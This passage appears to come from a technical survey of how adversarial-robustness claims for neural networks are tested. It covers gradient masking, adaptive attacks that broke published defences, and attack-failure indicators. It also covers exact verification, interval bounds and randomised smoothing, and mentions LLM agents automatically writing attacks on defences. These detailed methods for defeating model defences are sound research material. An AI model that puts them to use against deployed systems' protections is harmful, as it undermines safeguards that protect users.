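The margin loss has the gradient (−1, 1) with respect to the two logits, however large the lead is. Dividing both logits by ten before computing the cross-entropy also gives a usable gradient here, because it cuts the lead from 110 to 11.

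*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports results for defensive distillation, an early defence that produces a classifier with a saturated output. The original search left the classifier with 95% accuracy, and using the logits directly cut this to 1%. Auto-PGD left 99% with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the DLR loss. On another defence, which rejects suspicious inputs, cross-entropy left 3% and DLR left 68%, so neither loss is safe on every network.

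Saturation can occur without a deliberate defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two kinds of trained network that classify ballot images, and traced them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. The networks often gave one label a probability of exactly 1. A modified DLR loss solved the problem. The standard DLR loss needs a third logit, so it can't be used with only two labels.

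### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that reported robustness, without proof, against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly. The table lists the cases that have a published accuracy for comparison.

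| Defence | Obstacle to the search | Published accuracy (%) | After re-testing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | step function | 50 | 0 |
| The same, with adversarial training | step function | 80 | 30 |
| Image transformations | step functions, randomness | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | randomness | 32.8 | 0.0 |
| PixelDefend | vanishing gradients | 46 | 9 |
| Cascade adversarial training | none | 16 | 15 |

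Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, fell to 0% accuracy under attack. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step. A method for detecting perturbed images fell to 5%. Defense-GAN, a clean-up method that Athalye and colleagues tested on digits, was only partly broken and kept 55%. Mądry's adversarially trained network kept 47%, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured.

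The thermometer network with adversarial training was much less accurate under attack than Mądry's network, which used no encoding. The encoding had weakened the search used in training, so the network learned to resist only weak perturbations. Masking therefore damages training as well as testing. The original paper's results already suggested a problem with the search, since perturbations made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the direct search, which should have been stronger, cut it only to 80%.

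### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is a search that the tester designs for one particular defence, knowing how it works. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences, most of which had undergone such tests, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. They needed no new techniques, and blamed the earlier tests' failure to find these weaknesses on how researchers had applied the existing ones.

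One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image alters which values are kept, so the logits jump. The loss consists of small plateaus, and the gradient is correct on each plateau but gives no information about the next. Running ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of 40 only made the loss fluctuate.

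The attack succeeded when it averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image. With 100 steps, this takes two million gradients per image. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% on the normally trained network and from 50.0% to 0.16% on the adversarially trained one, so the defence had removed the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

Fixing a numerical problem in the loss is sometimes not enough to make an attack effective. One defence compares an image's features with a target for each label and uses the negative distances as logits. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, so the cross-entropy was saturated. Dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. An attack that moved the features directly towards a wrong label's target lowered it to under 0.5%.

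Another defence combined several networks through a numerically unstable chain of sigmoids and logarithms. An attack that removed the chain and changed the loss cut accuracy from the reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels from five random starts, and keeping any success found at any step, brought it below 5%.

A search can also have good gradients but the wrong objective. One defence detects perturbed images partly by their unusually high confidence, which PGD produces when it maximises the loss. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the perturbed image's logits match those of an ordinary image with a different label, averaging over the detector's noise. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector detected none of the images, compared with a claimed detection rate of 71.4%.

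### Defences that adapt at test time

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation or another iterative calculation on each new input. All nine were less robust than originally reported, and four made the underlying network less robust than it was without the defence.

Even a strong attack can test a defence poorly, as happened with SODEF. This defence passes the features from an adversarially trained classifier through a simulated dynamical system meant to pull small disturbances back to a stable point. Its developers reported 57.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.69% for the classifier alone. They tested SODEF by running AutoAttack on it directly and by transferring images from an AutoAttack run on the original classifier.

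By default, AutoAttack returns the unperturbed image when it finds no mistake. It found no mistake by the original classifier on about 54% of the images, so the transfer test ran SODEF on those images unperturbed. For the rest, AutoAttack doesn't keep increasing the classifier's confidence in a wrong label once it has found one, and a perturbation that barely works on one network may well fail on another.

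Croce and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on the original classifier with three losses, pushed each loss as high as possible on every image, and tested the resulting images on SODEF. SODEF's accuracy on 1,000 images was 52.2%, compared with 60.9% on images transferred from AutoAttack. The classifier alone kept 53.9% under AutoAttack, so SODEF's apparent gain had disappeared. Because the perturbations were made on another network, a direct search with good gradients might lower SODEF's accuracy further.

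Some of the other defences had larger drops in accuracy and needed much more computation. One took 518 times as long as the underlying network to classify an image, and its accuracy fell from 51.02% to 3.7%. Another made classification 176 times slower but kept 33.7% accuracy where its underlying network had 0%. Ordinary adversarial training achieves higher accuracy without that slowdown.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

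A 2024 defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere seemed to have better evidence to support it. It makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Its developers started from a blank image and searched for changes of any size that would make the network classify it as, say, a cat. The resulting image had cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were informative.

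Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking at the usual ε of 8/255. Much of it came from CrossMax, the rule for combining the layers' scores. For each label, CrossMax keeps the third-highest of the layers' normalised scores, so a small change in the image can switch which layer supplies the score. Zhang and colleagues made the perturbations on a copy of the defence that averaged the layers' scores instead, then tested them on the real defence. The table gives the defence's percentage accuracy on 100 images as they improved the search.

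| Search | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Plus transfer from the copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Plus averaging over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Plus a margin loss and further tuning | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The first version of this re-test ran several attacks in a row and mistakenly measured ε from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so the final perturbation could be ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the perturbed images and check them with a separate program, a check that any result from a complicated search needs.

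Adaptive attacks still matter for recent systems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defences for AI agents that view web-shop pages. When the attacker didn't know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. An attack that used BPDA for the compression and averaged over the noise cut these to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drops are too large to be chance. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still considers adversarial training robust in practice, but finds no defence that also scales well and comes with a proof.

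### Tests designed by AI agents

AI agents have automated part of the work of adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues had earlier concluded that such attacks can't be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of 51 published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent had to write a program that perturbed 1,000 images within a fixed ε, and it succeeded if the defence's accuracy fell below half of its accuracy on the unperturbed images.

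On the published defences, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51. It got 31 to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a single gradient step work on 13 and completed an iterative search on 11. Step functions in the code were the main obstacle to obtaining gradients. In one case the agent wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which gave the search no useful direction. When masked gradients remained, the agent never found a way to fix them. Old code was also a problem, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow.

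In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that a combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published ones. These models are more than a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. *Claudini* reports that AI agents have devised algorithms that outperform earlier methods of attacking language models.

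A program can easily verify an agent's success by checking the size of each perturbation and the resulting label. If the agent finds no adversarial example, one may still exist, so a failed attempt, like a failed PGD run, is not evidence of robustness.

### What the checks reveal and what they miss

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a failed search, one of which is that a single large step finds more errors than many small ones. Taking more steps should not lower the error found, so the longer search must have got stuck. If the program keeps the best perturbation, the error found can't fall within a single run, so the tester has to compare separate runs with different settings. The check also fails when the gradient is exactly zero, because one step and a thousand then give the same result.

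Accuracy should also fall towards zero at a large ε. With pixels between 0 and 1 and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5, an attack can turn every image the same uniform grey. The network gives grey a single label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally common labels. The defence with the unstable chain of logarithms still had a measured accuracy of nearly 40% at this ε, which proved that the search had failed. Its developers had taken the accuracy curve, which ended at this value, as evidence against masking because it was falling.

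A search's success at a large ε is weaker evidence that robustness at a small ε is real. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress the image, argues that such success makes the robustness more likely to be real. Ensemble Everything Everywhere is a counterexample, because searches with no limit on ε worked well on it while searches at 8/255 missed most of the damaging perturbations. Plotting the error found across the whole range of ε is more informative, since this error should never fall as ε grows. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports that it did fall for Auto-PGD on one network.

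A search without gradients should not beat one that uses them. Athalye and colleagues suggest checking this by testing 100,000 or more random points in the ball. *Keep It Real* used a variant of this check, replacing the gradient of one defence with random noise. The attack worked about as well as before, so the real gradient had helped little. But random search is usually weak in thousands of dimensions, and both searches can miss the same perturbation. If the gradient-free search does slightly better, as Square Attack did by 2 points on Mądry's digit network, some optimisation error remains, but the defence may still be useful.

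Pintor and colleagues turned such signs into six automatic indicators. They flag a search when:

- the gradient is zero or the program can't compute it;
- the loss varies by more than 10% on average at random points very close to the image;
- the run passes a damaging perturbation but returns a harmless one at the end;
- the last ten steps still supply more than 1% of the total improvement in the loss;
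- the perturbation fools a stand-in network but not the real one;
- the search fails even without a limit on the perturbation.

The third fault was common because the PGD code in four popular libraries, including CleverHans, returned the last perturbation even if an earlier one had succeeded. On one defence with random image transformations, the original search had found and then discarded a successful perturbation for 33% of the images. Fixing the flagged faults reduced that defence's accuracy from 32% to 0%. Similar fixes reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all from 67% to 9%.

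Pintor and colleagues warn that a search with no flags may still be too weak. They tested six more recent robust classifiers. On each, the unlimited search failed on at least two of ten images, and they call those evaluations unreliable. The flag is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't measure the size of the optimisation error, so it doesn't prove that the measured accuracies at the usual ε were much too high.

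Planting a known weakness in a network tests the search more directly. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer of Ensemble Everything Everywhere so that every image had a damaging perturbation nearby. The search from the original evaluation found one only 60% of the time. A search that fails this test is too weak, but one that passes could still miss real perturbations, because the planted ones may be easier to find.

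A finite-difference check compares the computed gradient with the actual change in the loss over a small move. *DRIFT* (2025) ran this check on its own defence along ten random directions per image and reports mismatches of about 0.001 to 0.01. These are reassuring only if they are relative errors, because absolute errors of that size would be similar to the slope itself. The median gradient had a length of 1.67, and a 224 × 224 colour image has about 150,000 components, so the slope along a random direction is typically only about 0.004. Moving along the computed gradient would be a sharper test, because the slope there should be 1.67. Even a perfect match shows only that the gradient is right locally, which wasn't enough to guide the search on k-winners-take-all.

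### Checks for reconstruction networks

Most of these checks need only an error and its gradient, so they work for reconstruction. They include comparing separate runs of different lengths, sampling random perturbations, replacing the gradient with noise, and measuring the improvement over the last ten steps. The finite-difference check would suit attacks like Genzel and colleagues' attack on total variation, which used the gradient of a shortened version of the solver.

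The gradient can vanish under squared error if the network's output saturates, even though the loss itself doesn't saturate in the way cross-entropy does. Suppose the last layer is a sigmoid, which squeezes each pixel into the range from 0 to 1. For an input of 20, the output is 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The sigmoid's slope is the output times one minus the output, so the computed slope is exactly zero. Clipping pixels to a fixed range also gives a zero gradient for any pixel outside that range. Running the search on the values before the sigmoid or clipping restores a gradient, but the reported error must still come from the full network.

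A search on a reconstruction network can be checked against explicit perturbations, since reconstruction has no accuracy that must fall to zero at a large ε. If ε is at least the length of the measurements Ax, then δ = −Ax lies in the ball and reduces the network's input to zero, so the worst-case error is at least ‖f(0) − x‖². If the measurements Ax′ of another test image x′ are within ε of Ax, a perturbation can replace Ax with Ax′, so the worst-case error is at least ‖f(Ax′) − x‖². A search that finds less than either value has failed. At an ε of a few per cent of the measurements' length, which is the range that usually matters, the first perturbation never fits in the ball and the second rarely does, so the check is of little use there.

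Perturbations from other networks are another check at small ε. If a perturbation made for network A causes a larger error on network B than the search on B found, the search on B was too weak. The check takes only one forward pass per image, and studies that compare several networks already have the perturbations.

Even when a network's gradients are not masked, a search can pass several of these checks and still miss the worst case, as the run from zero does in the one-input ReLU example. Random sampling would expose that failure, because the error exceeds the run's result of 0.04 on a tenth of the interval. But random sampling is a much weaker check when the input has thousands of measurements.

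## Comparing the search with exact solvers and proven bounds

A gradient search can fail even on a network whose gradients are not masked. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained a digit classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, then attacked an "eight" from the MNIST test set. PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts never changed the predicted label. An exact solver found a perturbation within the same limit that made the network classify the "eight" as a "two".

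They give two reasons for the miss, based on a plot of the loss in the plane that contains both perturbations. First, the damaging perturbations fill only a corner of the ball, and unless the step size becomes small enough, projection makes the search bounce between the edges without landing there. Second, over much of the ball, the gradient points towards the harmless perturbation that PGD returned. A shrinking step size, like Auto-PGD's, would help with the first problem but not the second. The plane covers only two of the image's 784 dimensions, so this account of the failure is plausible but incomplete.

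The error a search finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case error, so measuring how much the search missed requires either the exact worst case or an upper bound on it.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and let its error be

relu(x) + relu(−x), where relu(z) = max(0, z).

This network computes |x|, so its worst-case error is 1, at either end of the input range. Both ReLUs have their corners at zero. If the software takes the slope at a corner to be 0, the gradient there is 0, so a search that starts at zero never moves and reports an error of 0.

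Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives an upper bound without search. It calculates lower and upper limits for every number inside the network, layer by layer. Here relu(x) and relu(−x) are each between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is valid but twice the true maximum, because IBP bounds each ReLU separately and the two can't both reach 1 for the same x.

In a full-size network, if the inputs to a layer with weights W and offsets b have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the outputs have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU acts on the lower and upper limits separately. The calculation takes about as much work as two forward passes.

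Linear relaxation accounts for the shared input. On the interval from −1 to 1, relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, the straight line joining its values at the two ends. Likewise, relu(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and bounds relu(x) + relu(−x) by exactly 1.

Linear relaxation isn't always exact. The function relu(x + 0.5) − 2·relu(x) has a maximum of 0.5 on the same interval, at x = 0. Intervals give an upper bound of 1.5. For the relaxation, the first ReLU is at most 0.75(x + 1). The second has a minus sign, so it needs a line below it, and ax works for any slope a from 0 to 1. The resulting bound is the largest value of

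0.75 + (0.75 − 2a)x.

This is 1.5 for a = 0, 2 for a = 1 and 0.75 for a = 0.375. Modern verifiers choose such slopes by gradient ascent. If the ascent stops early, the bound is looser but still valid, whereas stopping PGA early makes a network look more robust than it is.

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem. For x from 0 to 1, both ReLUs in the last example are on, and the function is 0.5 − x, which is at most 0.5. For x from −1 to 0, the second ReLU is off, and the line that bounds the first from above is 0.5(x + 1), which is also at most 0.5. One split reduces the bound from 0.75 to the true maximum. In general, the verifier discards every piece whose upper bound is low enough and splits the others again, until no pieces of the ball remain or it finds a damaging perturbation.

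### Why exact answers take so long

Gowal and colleagues used a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The program gives the ReLU an output a and a switch s that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ us, a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

If s = 1, these constraints force a = z, and if s = 0, they force a = 0. Once the switches are set, the problem is linear, and a standard algorithm finds the maximum. For a classifier, the solver maximises the difference between each wrong label's logit and the right label's. If none of these maxima is positive, no perturbation in the ball gives a wrong label a higher logit than the right one.

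With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so 50 switches give about 10¹⁵. A solver skips most of them by bounding many at once, and a ReLU whose input can't change sign within the ball needs no switch. Tight interval limits therefore save a lot of work. Solving time depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. Relusplitter, a verification benchmark, makes networks harder to verify by rewriting them into equivalent ones in which more ReLUs can change sign.

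No known method avoids this growth on every network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cite work by Katz and colleagues from 2017 showing that the problem is NP-complete. One forward pass can check whether a given perturbation is damaging, but a fast method for deciding whether a damaging perturbation exists would also quickly solve a large class of hard problems, including the satisfiability of logical formulas.

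A benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, turns logical formulas into ReLU networks. A simple translation of this kind can use inputs of 0 and 1 for false and true. The clause "a or not b or c" fails only when b = 1 and a = c = 0, and relu(b − a − c) is 1 in that case and 0 in every other. To rule out fractional inputs, one can add x − relu(2x − 1) for each input x, which is positive when x is strictly between 0 and 1 and zero at both ends. Finding an input where every such term is 0 then amounts to solving the formula.

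NP-completeness describes a problem's hardest cases, and many individual cases are manageable. Four of the 13 tools in the competition solved all 100 of these formula problems, which had up to 100 variables. Three tools also solved all 186 problems about small networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished, but the 2026 limit was about two minutes per problem.

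### The measured gap between attack and proof

Exact solvers first made it possible to count the errors that PGD misses on real test images. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* reported such counts for digits in 2017, and Gowal and colleagues used its formulation. They ran the solver and PGD, with 200 steps and 10 restarts for PGD, on complete test sets. The table gives error rates in per cent for their best network in each setting, trained with interval bounds. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

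| Images and ε | No perturbation | Errors found by PGD | Not proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06 | 2.11 | 2.23 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 1.66 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66 | 6.12 | 8.05 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.66 | 10.34 | 14.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84 | 45.09 | 49.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51 | 65.23 | 67.96 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 14.82 | 32.46 | 37.60 |

The true error rate lies between the last two columns, so PGD missed errors on at most 0.12% of the digits at ε = 0.1 and at most about 5% of the images in any row. This is some of the best evidence that a careful search can come close to the true error rate. PGD may have missed fewer errors than this, because Gowal and colleagues counted every image the solver couldn't settle within ten minutes as an error.

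The evidence doesn't extend to the networks that people usually test with PGD. In the same comparison, an adversarially trained digit network had an error rate of 3.73% under PGD at ε = 0.3, compared with 6.12% for the network in the table. But the solver couldn't prove a useful upper bound in the time allowed, so the network's true error rate could be anywhere from 3.73% to 100%. A rate near 100% is very unlikely given how many attacks such networks have withstood, but nobody has measured the gap between their error rate under PGD and their true error rate. Training with interval bounds may also make PGD's estimate more accurate than it would be on other networks.

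The gap was larger on a network that Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues had trained to be easy for the same kind of solver to verify. At ε = 0.3, PGD found errors on 7.95% of digits, while 19.32% had no proof of robustness. One can learn little about PGD from this 11-point difference without knowing how many of those images the solver left undecided.

Ladner and colleagues report the undecided images separately. They describe a run of the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on six recent networks trained for provable robustness, with 10,000 test images per network and up to 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound. In the table, the attacked share is 100% minus the other three columns, which assumes that the network labels every undecided image correctly without a perturbation.

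| Images and ε | Network | Already wrong (%) | Attacked (%) | Proved robust (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 16.5 | 10.9 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| | wide | 14.6 | 10.8 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 42.8 | 20.4 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| | wide | 42.3 | 21.8 | 34.6 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 58.8 | 11.0 | 27.8 | 2.4 |
| | wide | 58.1 | 9.5 | 28.4 | 4.0 |

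On CIFAR-10, the verifier settled nearly every image at ε = 8/255, but at 2/255 it left too many undecided to rank the standard and wide networks. The standard network's robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wide network's is between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wide network is 2.0 points ahead on the upper bounds, which come from successful attacks, but 5.7 points behind on the lower bounds, which come from proofs.

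The competition itself used 60 problems from these networks, chosen to include many hard ones. α,β-CROWN proved robustness on 27, found damaging perturbations on 11 and left 22 undecided. SuperSimple, a much weaker tool, also found damaging perturbations on 11 but proved robustness on none. On 200 problems with CIFAR-100 images, α,β-CROWN proved 127 and refuted 33, while SuperSimple also refuted 33 but proved none. On these networks, stronger verifiers mostly added proofs rather than finding more errors. This is mildly encouraging for attacks, although the undecided problems could still contain errors that every tool missed.

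Stronger verifiers find more errors in networks where someone has deliberately hidden them from PGD, as in the SoundnessBench benchmark. Of its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN refuted 45, a tool called Vibecheck refuted 39, and the other tools refuted at most 14. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, which is a reason for some caution about its tool's lead. Still, the results show that gradient search can miss errors that other methods find within minutes, though the benchmark doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces networks with such errors.

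### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Interval bounds are usually far too loose on an ordinarily trained network, but training can tighten them. Gowal and colleagues compute the worst logits the intervals allow by setting the correct label's logit to its lower bound and every other logit to its upper bound. They then minimise a weighted sum of the cross-entropy on these logits and on the ordinary ones. The ball has to grow gradually during training, because their digit networks never got above 11.35% accuracy when they used the full ε of 0.4 from the start.

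After this training, the intervals alone were often nearly as good as the exact solver. On digits at ε = 0.3, they left 8.21% of the images without a proof, compared with 8.05% for the solver. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where the intervals left 55.88% without a proof and the solver left 49.98%. Training was also faster than adversarial training with seven PGD steps, taking 3.5 seconds instead of 8.5 for one pass through the data with a small digit network.

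Interval training lowers ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the interval-trained network mislabelled 50.5% of unperturbed images, compared with 20.3% for an adversarially trained one. The same trade-off persists in 2026. The standard network in the table above has a proved accuracy of 35.5% at this ε, half the roughly 71% that the leading RobustBench networks keep under attack. These are different networks, so the gap reflects both weaker proofs and lower accuracy, and doesn't measure what attacks miss.

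Newer training methods combine attacks with proven bounds. MTL-IBP, which produced the six networks above, minimises a weighted average of the PGD loss, which is never above the worst-case loss, and the interval-bound loss, which is never below it. SABR runs PGD first and then computes interval bounds over a small box around the perturbation it finds. Neither method's training loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so robustness has to be proved with a verifier after training.

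Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparisons of these methods have been misleading because each paper reports a single setting. A method can gain provable accuracy by giving up ordinary accuracy, so a single pair of numbers is weak evidence of which method is better. They tuned each method automatically across the whole trade-off between the two and found that recent progress was much smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially at larger ε. SABR tended to be better when ordinary accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP when provable accuracy did.

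Two other papers train the provable network to imitate a teacher network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses a teacher that resists attacks but has no proof of robustness. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports higher provable accuracy than that method but generally lower ordinary accuracy. According to both papers, the best results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 come instead from networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant.

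### Upper bounds for reconstruction networks

A Lipschitz constant L limits how much a network can enlarge the distance between two inputs. For every δ,

‖f(y + δ) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

With such an L, a bound on the worst-case reconstruction error takes two lines. By the triangle inequality, the distance from f(y + δ) to the true image x is at most the distance from f(y) to x plus the distance that the perturbation moves the output. If e = ‖f(y) − x‖ is the clean error as a length, then

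worst-case error ≤ (e + Lε)².

Suppose e = 2, ε = 0.5 and L = 1.6. The squared error can't exceed (2 + 0.8)² = 7.84. If PGA finds a squared error of 6.5 on this image, its optimisation error is at most 1.34. Computing the bound requires only the clean reconstruction, and one can average it over a test set just like ρ̂. Reporting both averages would give a range that certainly contains the mean worst-case error on those images.

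Finding a valid L that isn't far too large is difficult. A standard method multiplies the largest singular values of the layers, since a ReLU never enlarges a distance. In the network relu(x) + relu(−x), both layers have a largest singular value of √2, so the product is 2, although the smallest valid L is 1. The overestimate can grow with every layer because different layers stretch different directions. If one layer multiplies two components by 10 and 1 and the next by 1 and 10, the product of their largest singular values is 100, but together they stretch every vector by exactly 10.

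Pramanik and colleagues get a bound by designing the network around it. Their MRI reconstruction x is the solution of

λAᵀ(Ax − y) + F(x) = 0.

The first term makes the image fit the measurements, and F is a trained network that estimates the noise in x. They require F to be monotone with a constant m above 0, which means that for any two images

⟨F(x₁) − F(x₂), x₁ − x₂⟩ ≥ m‖x₁ − x₂‖².

Now change the measurements by δ, and let Δ be the resulting change in the reconstruction. Subtracting the two equations and taking the inner product with Δ gives

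λ‖AΔ‖² + m‖Δ‖² ≤ λ⟨δ, AΔ⟩.

The argument resembles the one by Auras and colleagues for classical methods, but the term m‖Δ‖² now limits the change in the image itself, including the part the scanner can't detect. If A doesn't lengthen any vector, then ‖Δ‖ ≤ (λ/m)‖δ‖, which is the bound Pramanik and colleagues give for small steps of their algorithm.

The same inequality gives a better constant. For any AΔ, λ⟨δ, AΔ⟩ − λ‖AΔ‖² is at most λ‖δ‖²/4, so ‖Δ‖ ≤ ½√(λ/m)·‖δ‖, with no condition on A. Pramanik and colleagues use m = 0.1. If λ is 1, for illustration, the published constant is 10 and this one is about 1.6. With e = 2 and ε = 0.5, the upper bound on the squared error falls from 49 to about 7.8.

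The guarantee depends on F being monotone. Pramanik and colleagues write F(x) as x − H(x), where H is a network that removes noise, and F is monotone if H has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 − m. In one version, they cap the largest singular value of every layer, which makes the guarantee strict but gives worse images. In the other, they estimate the Lipschitz constant of H by gradient ascent on the training images and penalise it when it approaches the limit. This gives better images, but the guarantee is no longer strict, because gradient ascent can miss the maximum and give too low an estimate, just as it can when searching for the worst-case error. They report that the two versions were about equally robust in experiments, which also relied on gradient search.

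A larger m makes the reconstruction provably more stable, but it also makes H treat different images more alike, so H removes noise less well. The two knee images discussed earlier differ by 5, but their measurements differ by only 0.1. From these measurements, a network with L = 10 gives reconstructions at most 1 apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by 2 or more.

Interval bounds also work for reconstruction. They give a lower and an upper limit for every output pixel, and the limit farther from the true value bounds that pixel's error. If a pixel should be 0.5 and its limits are 0.4 and 0.8, it contributes at most 0.09 to the squared error. In an ℓ2 ball, the first layer's limits can be computed exactly, because the largest weighted sum of the components of δ is ε times the length of the weight vector. After that layer, the method treats the values as independent, which can make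 the bound on the total error very loose for a large image. Exact solving is harder for reconstruction than for classification because squared error isn't linear in the network's output.

### Guarantees about probabilities

Randomised smoothing gives a proof for networks that are too large for exact solvers, but the proof applies to a different classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times and returns the label that the original network chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning label has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

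σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's label. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on an estimate from random samples and holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same label, the 99.9% lower bound on p is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Certifying one image this way takes 100,000 forward passes, the same number as 1,000 PGD runs of 100 steps.

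The certificate does not cover the original network without the noise, so PGD may easily change that network's label within the certified radius. The method also applies to reconstruction if one averages the outputs over the noise. When every output pixel lies between 0 and 1, a perturbation of length ε can change any averaged pixel by at most about 0.4ε/σ. Choosing σ four times as large as ε limits the change to 0.1, but that much noise may blur the details the scan was meant to show.

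Other methods keep the original network and estimate how common damaging perturbations are. In 2018, Webb and colleagues proposed estimating the probability that a random perturbation makes the network fail. Plain sampling is impractical if that probability is 10⁻¹², so they estimate it in stages. They draw random perturbations, keep the tenth with the highest errors, draw new random perturbations near those, and repeat. If the network first fails after 12 such stages, the estimated probability is 10⁻¹².

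Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures how bad the bad cases are. At a level of 10%, it is the average error over the worst tenth of all perturbations. In the one-input ReLU example at the beginning, the error exceeds 0.04 on a tenth of the interval. The average error on that tenth is 0.063, compared with a worst case of 0.09 and the 0.04 that a search from zero finds. As the level shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst case. To compute it for a share q, one can minimise

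t + (1/q)·E[max(0, L − t)]

over the threshold t, where L is the error under a random perturbation. This takes only random samples and no gradient with respect to δ.

For a scanner with no adversary, such measures are arguably more relevant than the worst case. They also give a more precise answer to Genzel and colleagues' question about random noise than 50 noise samples can. But they depend entirely on the assumed perturbation distribution, and real scanner faults such as k-space spikes don't look like Gaussian noise.

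They are also poor substitutes for a worst-case estimate. In hundreds of dimensions, damaging perturbations can occupy a negligible share of the ball, so a network can have an excellent CVaR at 1% and still fail under PGA. The staged method can reach much smaller probabilities, but if the damaging region is isolated, its random moves may never reach it, and the method then underestimates the risk, as a gradient search would.

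### Rounding and faulty verifiers

Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, while the computer that runs it rounds every result. Consider the function

x − [relu(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸], for x between −1 and 1.

In exact arithmetic it is 0 everywhere, and a verifier could prove this. In 32-bit arithmetic, the representable numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so x + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸. The bracket becomes 0, and the computer returns x, which can be as large as 1. No sensible training produces such weights, but the example shows how a correct proof about the ideal network can fail to hold for the program people use.

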